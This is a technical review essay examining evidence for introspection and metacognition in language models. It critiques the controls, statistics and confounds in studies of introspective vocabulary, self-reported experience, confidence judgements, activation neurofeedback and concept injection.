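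Only "mirror" and "expand" show a clear difference, and the difference for "expand" depends on a few extreme runs. Without outliers, the correlation for "expand" in self-examination drops to 0.38, and z would be only about 2.1. The correlation for "mirror" drops to 0.54, but the difference remains clear.

The weak result for "loop" comes largely from the small control sample. With 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval around the control correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and the correlation in self-examination was also about 0.44. Dadfar notes that 25 runs give 80% power to detect a correlation of at least 0.53. For a true correlation of 0.44, the power is only about 60%. Detecting the difference between 0.44 and 0.05 with 80% power would take about 91 runs in each condition.

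Fisher's test also assumes that the runs are independent. Five texts about roller coasters probably resemble one another, so the 25 texts contain less information than 25 unrelated ones. The z-values in the table, including those for Qwen, may therefore be too high.

### Topic, format and load

Even a convincing difference between the correlations would not establish its cause, because the self-examination runs and the descriptive texts differ in format as well as subject. A self-examination run is a very long numbered list, while the roller-coaster text is an essay. In a long list, a model can start to repeat itself, which would make successive activations more alike and could also multiply words such as "loop" and "recursive". In an essay, how often "loop" appears depends more on whether the subject is roller coasters or knitting. Word counts could therefore relate differently to autocorrelation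 in the two kinds of text even if the model monitored nothing.

One of the paper's own checks makes this more plausible. Dadfar correlated ten common control words with the activation measures in the same 50 runs. "Pull" reached r = 0.40 with autocorrelation, almost as high as the 0.44 for "loop", while the other control words stayed below 0.32. Dadfar explains that "pull" is a word from the method that follows the dynamics of the output by design. But "pull" names the steps of the list rather than describing the model's state, so its correlation suggests that the way the list unfolds can affect both word counts and autocorrelation.

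A different control does match the list format. In ten sessions with commercial models, Dadfar asked for 1,500 numbered steps describing a forest at dawn. The models wrote about moss, dew and the canopy and used no introspective terms, which shows that the format alone doesn't produce them. However, a list about a forest was unlikely to include a term like "resonance" anyway, and the result covers only vocabulary because researchers can't record these models' activations.

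The two lists may also differ in load. The model can describe the moss and then the dew without relating them. If it follows the self-examination instruction, each step concerns its own processing, which includes producing the previous steps, so the model has more to keep track of. It might instead ignore the instruction and write stock phrases, in which case the loads would be similar but neither list would involve monitoring. Comparing the self-examination list with the forest control doesn't show which of these happened.

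The roller-coaster essays match the counted words but lack both the format and the step-by-step dependence. An explanation of how water freezes changes the subject but also removes the dependence, since a model can write it without comparing each sentence with its earlier output. Such prompts are good controls for topic and vocabulary. To run a matched test of the "loop" pair, a researcher would need a long numbered list about something other than the model, with equally strong dependence between steps, in a model whose activations they can record.

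### Output length and the replication

Longer runs contain more words of every kind, so length could produce some of the correlations. Suppose that length correlates at 0.66 with the number of "loop" words and also at 0.66 with autocorrelation. The two would then correlate at 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44 even if nothing else connected them. If length correlates at only 0.4 with each, the standard adjustment gives

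(0.44 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.33

so some of the relation would remain.

Dadfar chose not to adjust the word counts for length. He argues that a model that examines itself more deeply writes more text and more introspective words, so adjusting for length would remove part of the effect. This concern is reasonable if deeper self-examination does cause longer output, and whether to adjust for consequences of introspection is a general problem in these comparisons. But run length could also vary because a model repeats itself or stops before step 1,000, and the 50 runs alone can't show which of these causes the variation.

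The paper does adjust for length elsewhere. In Llama, the word "the" correlated with spectral power at 0.65, higher than any introspective word, so Dadfar divided spectral power by the number of tokens. In Qwen, this reduced the correlation between "resonance" and mid-frequency power from 0.45 to −0.04, so length can explain all of that correlation. It can explain almost none of the correlation for the "mirror" pair, which was still 0.60 after the adjustment.

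Dadfar also argues that length cannot explain the "loop" result because the descriptive texts were longer and had no such correlation. This would be a good argument if length varied as much among those texts as among the self-examination runs. If all 25 descriptive texts had roughly the same length, length would produce no correlation among them, however long they were.

*Replication Data* (2026), a public dataset with code from a replication study, reports that the correspondence between vocabulary and activations does not hold after correcting for length or when tested across models. It reproduced the repetitive cycles and narrowing vocabulary but attributes them to extended generation in general, which agrees with the explanation based on long lists. The replication also makes the "mirror" pair less secure than its z-value suggests. However, Dadfar's own normalization left that pair almost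 unchanged, so the outcome may depend on the method of length correction. In the Manifund proposal, Dadfar planned a pre-registered replication and acknowledged that the main pairs might be flukes or specific to certain architectures.

Differences in prompt length can also mislead. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a difference between first-person and third-person prompts that the researchers first interpreted as a sign of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after most of the difference disappeared with longer first-person prompts.

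### Reports of subjective experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt use a much shorter self-examination prompt, the "focus on focus" instruction. Most of their results concern what models write. Each model received an induction prompt, continued it, and answered a question about what direct subjective experience, if any, there was in the current state of the interaction. Another language model judged whether the answer reported an experience.

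They compared the self-referential induction with three controls. The history control asked for a history of the Roman Empire that kept building on previous outputs. The conceptual control asked for ideas about consciousness, and the zero-shot control went straight to the final question. The conditions compare as follows:

| Condition | Words in induction | Builds on earlier output | Forbids abstract explanation | Subject |
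|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 47 | Yes | Yes | Focus itself |
| History | 34 | Yes | No | Roman Empire |
| Conceptual | 22 | No | No | Consciousness |
| Zero-shot | 0 | No | No | None |

Over 50 trials per condition, the self-referential induction produced reports of experience in 66% of trials with Gemini 2.0 Flash and in 96% to 100% with six other models. The controls produced almost none, except in Claude 4 Opus, whose rate was 82% after the history task, 22% after the conceptual task and 100% with no induction. The induction could not raise that model's rate above its 100% baseline. Its sample answers without an induction mostly express uncertainty, so the judge may have counted some uncertain answers as reports.

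The history control is the best match for load because it also requires continuous work on earlier output. Its low rates in most models show that this demand alone isn't enough to produce a high rate, and the conceptual control shows that the topic of consciousness isn't enough either. But neither control includes the induction's instruction to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". The judge was told to score denials and purely intellectual answers as zero. A typical control answer explains that a language model has no subjective experience, which is close to what the induction forbids. The induction may therefore raise the rate partly by discouraging the standard denial.

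Berg and colleagues tried five wordings, and all produced high rates. But each wording discourages abstract or third-person text, so the results can't separate the effect of that restriction from the effect of the self-referential part. Adding the same restriction to the Roman history prompt would be a more informative test.

In a second experiment, Berg and colleagues kept the induction prompt fixed and steered Llama 3.3 70B with features related to deception and roleplay. The model affirmed being conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. Prompt load can't explain this difference, because the prompt was the same. Berg and colleagues argue that the result counts against roleplay as an explanation. It shows that activations influence what the model says about itself, but it doesn't measure monitoring.

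The third experiment asked models to describe their current state in five adjectives. Answers from different models were slightly more alike after the self-referential induction than after the history task, with mean cosine similarities of 0.657 and 0.628. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models settle into a shared state, but copying from the prompt could explain much of the similarity. Common adjectives after the induction included "focused", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", which closely echo the induction. After the history prompt, which asks for an "informative text", models wrote "informative" and "historical". The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁵⁵, is far too small because the test treats 9,591 pairs as independent when they come from only 139 answers.

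The results of the last experiment are harder to explain by load. Models attempted 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3, and then reflected on any internal conflict. Their reflections were most introspective after the self-referential induction, followed by the zero-shot control, with the conceptual and history controls lowest. If any additional task made models more introspective, the conceptual and history prompts should have raised the score above the zero-shot level, but they lowered it. The self-referential prompt had more instructions than either, so the comparison still doesn't control for load.

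The effect may not extend to ordinary questions. Berg and colleagues found stronger effects in newer and larger models. But in 2026, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* reported that open models with up to 70 billion parameters consistently denied being sentient, and that larger Qwen models denied it more confidently. Classifiers trained on the models' activations gave no evidence that the denials were untruthful.

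Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, tested how consistent the reports are. They asked Gemini four questions about its experience after the induction, four philosophical questions and four with verifiable answers, 30 times each. Instability, which is 1 minus the average similarity between answers to the same question, was 0.343 for the questions about experience, 0.192 for the philosophical questions and 0.105 for the verifiable ones.

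The philosophy questions are a good control for the lack of a correct answer, but only the questions about experience followed an earlier turn. The model wrote a new continuation of the induction in every trial, so each of these answers followed different text, which could make answers less consistent on any subject. Asking the philosophy questions after the Roman history prompt would show how much of the instability comes from the earlier turn.

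## Confidence and effort signals compared with item difficulty

A model that reports low confidence may have detected a gap in its own knowledge, or it may have detected that the question is obscure or technical, a kind that is hard for anyone. An outside observer could judge that difficulty from the question alone, and the judgement would still correlate with the model's accuracy, because questions that are hard for anyone are usually hard for this model too. Self-knowledge in a stronger sense requires privileged access, meaning information about the model's own states that an observer could not recover from the input.

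Shared difficulty is closely related to load, since harder questions often demand more work. If a confidence report reflects only difficulty, an activation pattern that accompanies the report may just be the kind of difficulty signal that probes can already decode.

### One difficulty scale for 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific coding. The models answered yes or no for each question. Moran and Whiting were looking for "individuated" metacognition, meaning a model's ability to assess, without attempting a question, its own capability on that question, beyond what a signal shared by all models explains.

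Here is how four imaginary models might respond to five questions:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 (hardest) | No | No | No | Yes |

Models A, B and C order the questions the same way and differ only in how readily they answer yes. One number per question (its difficulty) and one per model (its threshold) are enough to reproduce all 15 of their answers. Model D answers yes as often as B, but it doesn't fit the scale because one of the two questions it answers yes to is the one that the other three all decline.

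An ordinary correlation hides the agreement. Between A and C it is only 0.25, because A answers yes four times and C only once. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each answer comes from a continuous, normally distributed signal with a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the underlying signals. For A and C it is 1, because C never answers yes where A answers no. If every signal follows a single shared scale plus noise, the correlation between models i and j is

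correlation = λ(i) × λ(j)

where λ is the correlation of a model's signal with the shared scale. Apart from its diagonal, a correlation matrix of this form has rank one.

The confidence answers came closest to this pattern on SQuAD, a set of reading questions that Moran and Whiting turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages. The first factor accounted for about 55% of the variance, and the others accounted for much less. MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and LegalBench also had a dominant first factor, but three or four factors mattered in total. Mathematics and coding had no single scale, so the rank-one finding applies to factual questions. The method may not work in those two domains, since some of the estimated matrices had negative eigenvalues, which a true correlation matrix cannot have. Moran and Whiting treat these results as exploratory.

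Even there, it doesn't rule out self-monitoring. Performance on SQuAD was also close to rank one, with a first factor of about 68%. If 20 models have learned much the same facts, they will give similar confidence answers even if each monitors its own knowledge perfectly.

Moran and Whiting also compared each question's position on the confidence scale with its position on the performance scale. On SQuAD the correlation was 0.59, but it dropped to 0.23 after they removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. Some of this drop is expected, because removing the extremes of two variables lowers their correlation even if the relation in the middle stays the same. Most of the other correlations also moved towards zero. The clear exception was a version of the mathematics test in which models were told they had answered correctly with extra information and asked whether they could have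 done so without it. There the correlation hardly changed (0.36 and 0.34).

### Predicting a relative advantage

To test whether a model has information specifically about itself, Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. For each question, they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same with correctness. They calculated Kendall's τ between the two sets of differences. τ is positive if a model tends to outperform the other on questions where it is more confident, and zero if there is no relation. If a question's difficulty affects both models' confidence in the same way, the subtraction removes that effect.

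Models that differ in overall accuracy can get a high τ without any information about individual questions. Suppose A and B in the table are right on exactly the questions to which they answer yes. The differences between them are then (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) for both confidence and correctness, so τ is 1, although both models use the same difficulty scale and A is only stronger overall. B and D are a more informative pair because each gets two questions right. If they too are right exactly where they answer yes, the differences are (0, 1, 0, 0, −1) for both measures. τ is again 1, but a shared difficulty scale cannot produce these differences.

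For the real models, the average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems. Moran and Whiting then shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence and correctness on each question paired. This preserves how well a model's confidence tracks its own accuracy but breaks the link between models, so shared difficulty no longer cancels out. Shuffling raised τ on every benchmark except MathBench, which suggests that most of the tracking depended on information the models share. The small effect in the real data disappeared when the comparison included only models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's self-assessments are about as likely to describe Gemini's performance as Claude's own.

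The test is strict, but it has little power when two models get mostly the same questions right, since neither has much of an advantage over the other to predict. A yes-or-no answer also discards finer differences in confidence. The test covers only what models report, so their activations could contain private information that their answers don't reveal.

In a second analysis on a finer scale, Moran and Whiting asked a representative model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of yes answers to predict whether it would be correct. In six of seven cases, the average answer of all the models was a better predictor. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, a question the model answered correctly scored higher than one it answered incorrectly 75% of the time with the average answer and 62% with the model's own. However, averaging cancels errors specific to individual models, so the average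 could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge.

A simple classifier also predicted correctness better than the model's own yes-or-no answers on three benchmarks. It used surface features of the question and of the text in which the model reasoned about its confidence, such as length and the number of hedging words. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers. The model's text evidently contains information that its yes-or-no answers do not reflect, but this information could be about difficulty too, if models write more about questions that are hard for anyone.

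### The MathBench exception

Results on one benchmark, the MATH dataset (which Moran and Whiting call MathBench), seemed to show real self-knowledge. The average τ was 0.072, and it stayed about the same among models of similar accuracy.

They then separated models trained to reason at length from models without such training. The effect was concentrated in mixed pairs, with one model of each type, which had a median τ of 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it first and based their answer on the attempt. A rule-based detector identified these inline solutions from features such as mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases that introduce a result. These solutions could explain the positive τ in mixed pairs, because a model that has just worked through a problem has better information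 about whether it can solve it than one that judges from the question alone.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Inline solving occurred in only a plurality of the questions behind the high values. When two reasoning models both attempt a problem, each should also gain information about its own attempt, so it isn't clear why the effect would vanish in those pairs unless the models succeed on mostly the same problems. A more direct test would make the models answer yes or no without reasoning first. If the explanation is right, the effect in mixed pairs should then disappear.

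Whether inline solving counts as metacognition depends on the definition. Moran and Whiting exclude it because they require the model to assess an ability without using it. But psychologists would normally call it monitoring when a person tries to recall a name, fails, and reports not knowing it, even though that report also relies on an attempt.

Inline solving is a problem for activation studies under either definition. A researcher might ask "Can you solve this?" to elicit a single introspective judgement. If the model responds by solving the problem, the activations will reflect much more first-order processing than the researcher intended.

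### Training models to report what they know

Weak self-reports could mean that models have self-knowledge but haven't learned to express it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to do so. They asked a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether the model knew the answer. Their main measure was

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

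The hit rate is the share of yes answers among questions the model gets right, and the false-alarm rate is the share among questions it gets wrong. The function z converts a proportion into standard normal units. A general tendency to answer yes raises both rates, so it doesn't by itself produce a high d′.

The training method creates many variants of a model by adding random noise to its weights, scores each variant, and moves the weights towards those of the best-scoring variants. When a variant claimed to know an answer, it earned two points if its answer was correct and none if it was wrong. When it denied knowing the answer, it earned one point whether or not its answer was correct.

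Training raised d′ in all five open models. In Qwen2.5-3B it rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of three commercial models, which scored 0.95. The trained Qwen model answered yes for about 71% of the questions it got right and 31% of those it got wrong.

Park and colleagues name difficulty as a heuristic that can imitate self-knowledge, but d′ doesn't correct for it. For example, a model might get 70% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right on a test with equal numbers of each. If it answers yes to every easy question and no to every hard one, its hit rate is 0.7 and its false-alarm rate is 0.3. Its d′ is then about 1.05, higher than for any model in the study, even though it used only difficulty.

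Transfer to new formats doesn't distinguish metacognition from sensitivity to difficulty either, because a better sense of which questions are hard would transfer in the same way. The researchers gave the trained models a single prompt, not used in training, that allowed them to reply "I don't know". The 3B model's choice of whether to give that reply matched its actual knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60% before training. The gains also carried over to other datasets and languages.

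Their test with invented facts is more informative. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about events that never happened, and then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. If the researchers chose that half at random, the taught questions were no easier for other models than the untaught ones. Another model could not tell them apart from the text, so the result is evidence of information beyond shared difficulty.

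It is less certain what the model detected. Invented facts rule out familiarity from earlier training, though Park and colleagues argue that they rule out familiarity as a cue altogether. The model had seen the taught questions during the experiment, and may have recognised them without assessing whether it could retrieve the answers. Training it on some fictional questions without their answers would test this, because those questions would be familiar, but the model should deny knowing the answers if it is assessing retrieval.

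Park and colleagues also found that the largest 10% of the weight changes alone raised the 1.5B model's d′ on trivia from 0.20 to 0.75, compared with 0.93 for all the changes. They suggest that a specialised metacognitive subnetwork might exist, but a subnetwork that estimated difficulty could give the same result.

### Tracking accuracy or consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They fine-tuned ten open models, each with a linear probe, to predict before answering how likely they were to choose the right option on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers then tested the models on whole categories of questions held out from training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

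The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The increase may overstate the effect of training, because the first figure comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from the probe.

They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. It takes no account of which option is correct. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

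On the medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, chance level with four options, although accuracy on many questions was lower because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across all the datasets, the predictions followed accuracy more closely when questions resembled the training questions, and consistency more closely when they didn't.

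Yax and colleagues call tracking accuracy third-person metacognition, because an observer could also learn from examples how well a model does on a topic. In the arithmetic test, the held-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as addition and subtraction with similar numbers. An observer with the same results could also estimate difficulty from the operator and the number of digits.

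They call the tracking of consistency first-person because the model reads a property of its own state. This signal transferred to new topics and persisted when the probe was in the middle of the network, so the probe was not just copying the output probabilities. The signal is a better candidate for self-knowledge than topic-level accuracy, but if other models are consistent on the same questions, a general sense of difficulty would also predict consistency. Applying Moran and Whiting's approach here would mean checking whether one trained model's predictions fit its own consistency better than they fit another model's.

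The predictions also come from a copy of the model that fine-tuning has left unable to answer questions, so the copy is predicting the original model's accuracy. And a probe that finds a state leading to consistent answers may be decoding first-order activity directly, so finding that state doesn't show that the model has a second state representing the first.

### Holding the question constant

Another way to deal with difficulty is to keep the question the same and change only the framing. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this for six states that they consider metacognitive. For each state they built 200 pairs of prompts, placing one of two fixed prefixes before the same mathematics or knowledge question. They then trained probes at every layer to distinguish the two framings from the residual stream at the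 last prompt token. The following table paraphrases the prefixes and adds what else differs between them:

| State | First framing | Second framing | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually | Formality |
| Self-assessed capability | The model is an expert | The model is small and error-prone | Stated ability |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | It is only practice | Stated stakes |
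| Computational effort | Give only the final answer | Take time and show all reasoning | Requested steps and length |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a researcher | Explain to a young child | Requested vocabulary |
| Intentionality | Give a precise, factual answer | Explore creatively | Requested content |

The best probes averaged 63% accuracy in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and were almost perfect in Qwen3-30B. Question difficulty cannot explain this accuracy, because each question appears equally often with each framing. The prefixes that Li and colleagues show are similar in length, so length probably doesn't explain it either.

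The wording is still uncontrolled, because all prompts with the same framing begin with the same prefix and a probe can succeed by detecting its words. In Qwen3-30B, the effort probe was already perfect at the output of the first layer, which is more expected if it detects traces of nearby words than if it detects a state the model has to work out.

Li and colleagues also tested the probes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the probes were not trained on. Average accuracy was between 68% and 94% in the four Qwen models. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on the type of question. But the new prompts used the same framing templates, so a probe that only detected the templates' wording would transfer too. Testing the probes on paraphrases that share few words with the original prefixes would be more informative.

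The framing can also change the task. One effort framing calls for a single answer, while the other also calls for written steps. The steps add operations, but writing them down may reduce how much the model has to keep in progress at once. The two framings therefore differ in load for the same question, though it's unclear which has the higher load. The capability framings call for the same answer but include a statement of how capable the model is. A probe that separates them decodes information from the prompt, which doesn't require any assessment by the model. None of the 12 framings contains an instruction to monitor anything.

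Li and colleagues argue that the six probe directions reflect separate states rather than a single factor such as prompt difficulty, because the directions are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of at most 0.25. But even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. When they analysed the average differences between framings, a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance. They interpret this component as a signal that the prompt has been modified. But both framings in a pair add a prefix, so the effect of simply having a prefix should cancel when one framing is subtracted from the other. A large difference for one of the six states could also produce a dominant component.

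The results for the largest Qwen model and for Llama-4-Scout are less certain than they look. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of one seventh, which suggests test sets of seven prompts, although the split described in the paper would give 80. A probe that guesses gets at least five out of seven right 23% of the time. For Llama, the best of 48 layers reached only five out of seven for three of the six states, which is about what would happen by chance.

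### Steering effort and capability

To test whether the models use the decoded information, Li and colleagues steered them by adding or subtracting each probe direction and compared the responses.

In Qwen3-14B, accuracy on mathematics questions was 25% with the capability direction subtracted and 44% with it added. The paper describes this as evidence that the direction affects the quality of reasoning, but it used only 16 questions, so the increase is from four correct answers to seven. Even if three questions changed from wrong to right and none changed back, a sign test gives p = 0.25. In Qwen3-30B, the same intervention lowered the number of correct answers from 14 to 13 and increased hedging.

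The effort direction had a clearer effect. In Qwen3-30B, it reduced the average response from 680 words to 491, with 13 correct answers in one condition and 14 in the other. The direction therefore seems to influence how much the model writes, which would be expected if it carries the instruction to give only the final answer. But a model can follow a length instruction without monitoring its own effort. In Qwen3-14B, the direction moved the composite effort score slightly the wrong way.

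Adding all six directions together also gave mixed results. Five of the six composite scores moved as predicted in Qwen3-30B, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of independent control. Across all five models, only 16 of 30 scores moved as predicted, close to the 15 expected if the signs were random. The scores mostly measure stylistic features such as headings, hedging words and response length, so even a consistent shift would be weak evidence that the model had assessed itself.

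## Activation feedback and injected concepts with stricter controls

The results of two influential experiments on language models could reflect self-monitoring, but they could also reflect the content of the input or a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Load is not one of the main alternative explanations. The experiments matter here because other researchers later repeated them with controls that share the suspected property but lack the introspective one. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, describes several of these controls.

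### Labels computed from a model's activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live signal computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. Their prompts contain sentences labelled 0 or 1, and the model has to predict the label of a new sentence. The researchers compute each label from the model's own activations:

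1. They run the model on the sentence and record the residual stream at one layer.
2. They average the recorded vectors over the sentence's tokens.
3. They project the average onto a chosen axis, which gives a single number.
4. They convert the number to 0 or 1.

The sentences are short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. One axis comes from a probe trained to separate the moral sentences from the immoral ones. The other axes are principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

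Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels more accurately with more examples. It did best on the morality axis, and better on early principal components than on later ones. It did worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor their activations, but only within a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space.

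However, a label computed from the morality axis will usually agree with whether the sentence describes something immoral. The model could learn that 1 marks the immoral sentences and classify the new sentence accordingly, as it would if a person had written the labels. An early principal component might likewise follow a sentence's topic or length. Jack Lindsey raises the same objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

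### Random relabelling and input-only probes

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, which removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences. The trained probe still defines a direction, though an arbitrary one, and they projected new sentences onto it to get 0s and 1s as before. These new labels still come from the model's activations. A model could learn to predict them if it could read its position along the direction, but not by judging whether the sentences were immoral.

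With these labels, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to nearly what it would get by always giving the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B gave similar results. The content explanation predicts this, but the models may also have done worse because relabelling made the direction harder to read. The researchers trained the probe on 900 sentences, and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can separate almost any assignment of labels. It may therefore have found a direction along which activations vary little, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do worse on such directions.

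The second control avoids this problem because it leaves the labels unchanged. Singh and colleagues averaged each sentence's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before any layer processes them. This average reflects which words are in the sentence but not their order or how they relate. They trained linear probes on 100 to 400 examples to predict the principal-component labels from this average, and compared them with models given the same number of examples in their prompts. The probes were at least as accurate as the models.

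So the task doesn't require privileged access, though the models could still have used their activations instead of the words to reach the same labels. Singh and colleagues accept that some version of the task might require privileged access, but the published results don't establish that the models have it.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt can contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The task sorts the model's activations into three groups by how strongly they represent one of the competing answers, and the model has to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On a balanced test set, where guessing gives 33%, the probes were right 49% to 53% of the time and the models 39%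 to 47%. The two names therefore contain much of the information needed to predict the labels. The comparison doesn't show that the models were worse at the task, because the probes had 450 training examples and the models only 30.

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations, for instance by writing a sentence that would receive a given label. Models did this best on the morality axis. But if the examples labelled 1 are immoral, a model can succeed by writing another immoral sentence, which takes only ordinary control over text. Prompts that targeted an early principal component also usually changed that component less than prompts targeting other axes did. One would expect the opposite if the model were controlling the particular activations behind the labels.

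In a harder version, the researchers supply the sentence, and the model has to shift its activations without changing the words. Lindsey suggests that a shift could still be a by-product of preparing to write something like the examples. He notes a similar limitation in his own test of whether a model can think about a word while writing about something else.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, redesigned the control task so that a third party could not infer the target from the prompt. They found no reliable control under this condition. A later study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), reports limited control, so the question may not be settled.

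### Concepts injected into the activations

Lindsey's main experiment meets the privileged-access requirement by changing the activations directly. He computed a vector for each word by recording a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream while the model processed this prompt. The prompt is the same whether or not he injects a vector, so an observer who reads only the prompt cannot tell which trials include an injection.

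At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output. There were no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, so the upper end of a 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 3%, well below 20%.

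Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. An injected vector might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so he injected the same vectors before unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, which it could easily do by claiming to detect it. He therefore let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors before the model detected them at all, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

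These checks don't rule out anomaly detection, which Lindsey proposes as a possible mechanism. A model might contain a circuit that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. In his experiment, activations are unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a detector of unusual states would give the same answers as a detector of injections. He also says he has no direct evidence of a second state that represents the injected one.

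### The "gaslight" condition

To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials that make the model's state unusual through text alone. Before the usual question, the prompt contains lines such as "You are obsessed with X" and "Everything revolves around X". They call this the gaslight condition. If the model can answer only "injection" or "nothing", the explanations make different predictions:

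| Trial | Unusual state | Activations altered directly | Answer from an anomaly detector | Answer from an injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Injection | Yes | Yes | Injection | Injection |
| Gaslight | Yes | No | Injection | Nothing |

In a second version, the model could also answer "prompt manipulation". A model that can distinguish the two sources should then choose "injection" on injection trials and "prompt manipulation" on gaslight trials. The results for five open models were:

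| Model | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Detected many injections with few false positives, but also reported injections on gaslight trials | Near chance, with too many "injection" answers |
| Qwen-3-32B | Same pattern | Mostly "nothing" |
| Gemma-3-27B | Largely reproduced Lindsey's result | Mostly "nothing" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detected some injections, less clearly than the 70B model | Guessed between the two interventions |
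| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reported an injection | Almost always "nothing" |

Every model that reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two answers isn't enough to show that a model is aware of interventions on its activations. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think researchers could probably train a model to tell the two interventions apart.

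Failure with three answers wasn't always complete. When the researchers phrased the instructions as a short conversation, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

| Trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

With equal numbers of each trial type, the model would be right (66.1 + 40.2 + 27.7) / 3 = 44.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Most of this advantage comes from separating injection trials from control trials. When the model reported an intervention of either kind, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injection trials and 38% on gaslight trials. This difference is in the right direction, but it is weak evidence that the model can tell the two trial types apart, because the rate of "injection" answers on injection trials had a standard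 deviation of almost 15 percentage points across concepts.

The same figures suggest that the gaslight text was less noticeable than the injections. The model reported some intervention on 78% of injection trials and 45% of gaslight trials, compared with 34% of control trials. If gaslight trials disturb the model less, an anomaly detector could also respond differently to the two. A better match would need a manipulation check showing that both interventions make the model's state equally unusual.

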